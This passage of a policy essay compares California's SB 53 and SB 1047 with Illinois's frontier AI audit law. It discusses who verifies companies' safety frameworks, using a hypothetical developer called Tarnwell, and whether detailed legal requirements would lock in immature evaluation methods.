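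The code also lets each company choose its own tiers, so two companies with measurable tiers could still treat the same model differently. Tarnwell might set a tier at 10 networks and a competitor at 18. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's approach and others, finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and scope even where the broad outlines of their rules are becoming clearer.

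### Who checks?

Critics of SB 53 object more to the lack of anyone to verify what companies write than to the law's wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". The law requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require an independent audit.

An earlier draft of California's AI safety law included annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the enacted law omits them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the result "very light-touch".

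SB 53's supporters can reply that it was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it as a blueprint for transparency measures that produce such evidence. The Carnegie study describes an arrangement in which companies design their own practices and government bodies verify their claims, but adds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

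The law's one built-in check is that employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company can't retaliate. An engineer at Tarnwell would know if the team had given the model three attempts per network instead of ten, but she could report this as a broken promise only if the framework had promised ten.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act makes Illinois the first state to require companies to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the audits start in 2028 and that penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

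DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits. If Illinois requires no more detail than California, its auditors may have little to check. If Tarnwell's framework said that the company "applies appropriate safeguards", an auditor could confirm only that some safeguards exist and that somebody considered them appropriate. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem because it required both an audit and a protocol specific enough to check. However, auditors who must sign their findings may press companies for clearer wording, which could improve frameworks without a change in the law.

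Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that California's legislature returned to the subject in 2026, approving a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney to establish a role for independent organisations that verify claims about AI safety. The bill then went to the governor. Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies with the vaguest frameworks could stay out of it. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

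### Would a detailed law freeze bad methods?

The main argument against requiring more detail is that the science is too young. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Carnegie's writers also worry that acting too soon could entrench policies that don't work. If legislators had written the hacking tests of 2024 into law, companies might still be running them on models that get every question right.

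The same two sources also warn that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI improves suddenly. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the early action should be a detailed test.

A law can require detail without choosing the method. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that SB 1047 set only high-level requirements and left developers to design the details of their protocols. The bill's replication rule would have applied to whatever tests a company was using at the time. Tarnwell could have replaced its 20 networks every month, as long as it kept a proper record of each set.

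A law that punishes departures from a published framework could still discourage companies from updating their methods. Under SB 53, a company that switched to better tests without first amending its framework, as Anthropic arguably did under its 2023 policy, might be breaking the law. It could protect itself by amending the framework and explaining why. This would take a few hours and would also let outsiders know which tests to use.

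I find it harder to answer the objection that full replicability may be impossible to achieve, as the attempts to repeat cancer experiments suggest. Internal records should be much better than a published paper, but those of a study with human participants would probably still leave another team with questions. If the law treated every unanswered question as a violation, companies might run fewer of the difficult studies that regulators most need. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by requiring companies to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", so a court would have had to decide how many gaps were too many.
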